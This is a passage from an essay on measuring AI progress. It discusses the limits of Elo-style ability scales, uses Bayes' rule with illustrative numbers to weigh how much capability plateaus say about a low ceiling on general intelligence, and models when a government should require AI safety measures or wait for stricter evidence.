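The curve has the same form as the Elo formula, with a test in place of the opponent, and it has the same problems. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, so a model rated 150 isn't 19% more capable than one rated 126. The scale also has no maximum, and if the best models get full marks on every test, their ability can't be determined until somebody writes a harder one.

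A commenter on *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* notes that nobody publishes a test that models have already mastered, and that test writers set the difficulty so that scores don't reach the top too soon. Score curves on single tests would therefore look much the same whether AI was improving quickly or slowly. Stitching tests together corrects for some of this by estimating how much harder each new test is, but it can include only abilities that someone has turned into a test.

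The rise is evidence against a ceiling at GPT-4's level. We can infer little from it about a higher ceiling, because growth that will eventually level off looks almost unlimited early on, and Jones's Hex programs improved at the same rate until they played almost perfectly.

### How far a plateau should change your mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a plateau should count. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that the ceiling on general intelligence is low. If you would expect to see some piece of evidence with probability a under a low ceiling and b under a high one, your belief after seeing it should be

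new belief = 0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7b)

Plateaus in narrow tasks are likely whether the ceiling on general intelligence is low or high, because games have a best possible result and tests have a maximum score. If the probability of a plateau is 95% under a low ceiling and 90% under a high one, seeing a plateau should raise your belief in a low ceiling only from 30% to 31%.

A stricter test would apply new methods, better data and much more computing power to a task known to have plenty of room for improvement. If progress still stalls, task limits and measurement limits are ruled out, and limits in methods, data and computing power are less likely. Suppose a plateau has a 60% chance of surviving this test if the ceiling is low and a 15% chance if it is high.

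| Evidence | Probability if the ceiling is low | Probability if the ceiling is high | Belief in a low ceiling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plateau in a narrow task | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Plateau survives the strict test | 60% | 15% | 63% |
| Plateau doesn't survive the strict test | 40% | 85% | 17% |

Collecting more ordinary plateaus adds little evidence. Seven independent ones would raise the belief to 38%, but the seven cases in the earlier comparison aren't independent. Several involve similar neural networks, and people chose to discuss them because progress had slowed.

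None of the seven passes the strict test. KataGo misses winning moves in small endgames, but an exact solver finds them. The closest candidate may be predicting where water and ions gather around RNA. The assessors had an estimate of the best possible score, and every submission fell well short of it. But that was a single round of CASP, which can't show that progress has stopped.

The 15% figure is also open to dispute, because even under a high ceiling, a hard problem may resist every method people have thought of so far. If you put that probability at 40%, a plateau that survives the strict test raises your belief only to 39%.

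### Whether to wait for better evidence

We can use the same numbers to work out when to delay a costly decision. Suppose a government could require safety measures that cost 50 units and would prevent a harm of 100 units. For simplicity, assume that without the measures the harm is certain if the ceiling is high and impossible if it is low. With a 70% chance of a high ceiling, doing nothing has an expected cost of 70 units, so the government should require the measures, which cost 50.

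This government gains nothing by waiting to see whether another ordinary plateau occurs, because it would act either way. Seeing one would lower the expected harm from 70 to 69, which is still more than 50, and not seeing one would raise it to 82.

The strict test could change the decision. There is a 28.5% chance that the plateau survives it, in which case the expected harm falls to about 37 and the government does better not to act. Otherwise it acts and pays 50. The average cost is

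0.285 × 36.8 + 0.715 × 50 ≈ 46.25

so the result of the test is worth 3.75 units, if it arrives at once and costs nothing.

Waiting is also risky, because the harm may occur before the government acts. In 59.5% of cases, the ceiling is high and the test leads the government to act anyway, but later. If the chance that the harm occurs during the wait in those cases is more than about 6%, the expected loss is greater than 3.75 units and the government should act immediately.

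The cost of the measures also matters. If they cost 30 units, the government should act whatever the test result. If they cost 75, it wouldn't act on its present beliefs, so waiting for the test adds no risk. The test is then worth about 5.9 units.

The assumption that a low ceiling is safe matters most. Machines only slightly more capable than people could still do great damage if they were fast, cheap and numerous. If the expected harm under a low ceiling were 40 units instead of zero, the expected harm after a plateau had survived the strict test would be about 62 units, more than the 50 that the measures cost. The government would then act regardless of the test result, so it would gain nothing by waiting for it.
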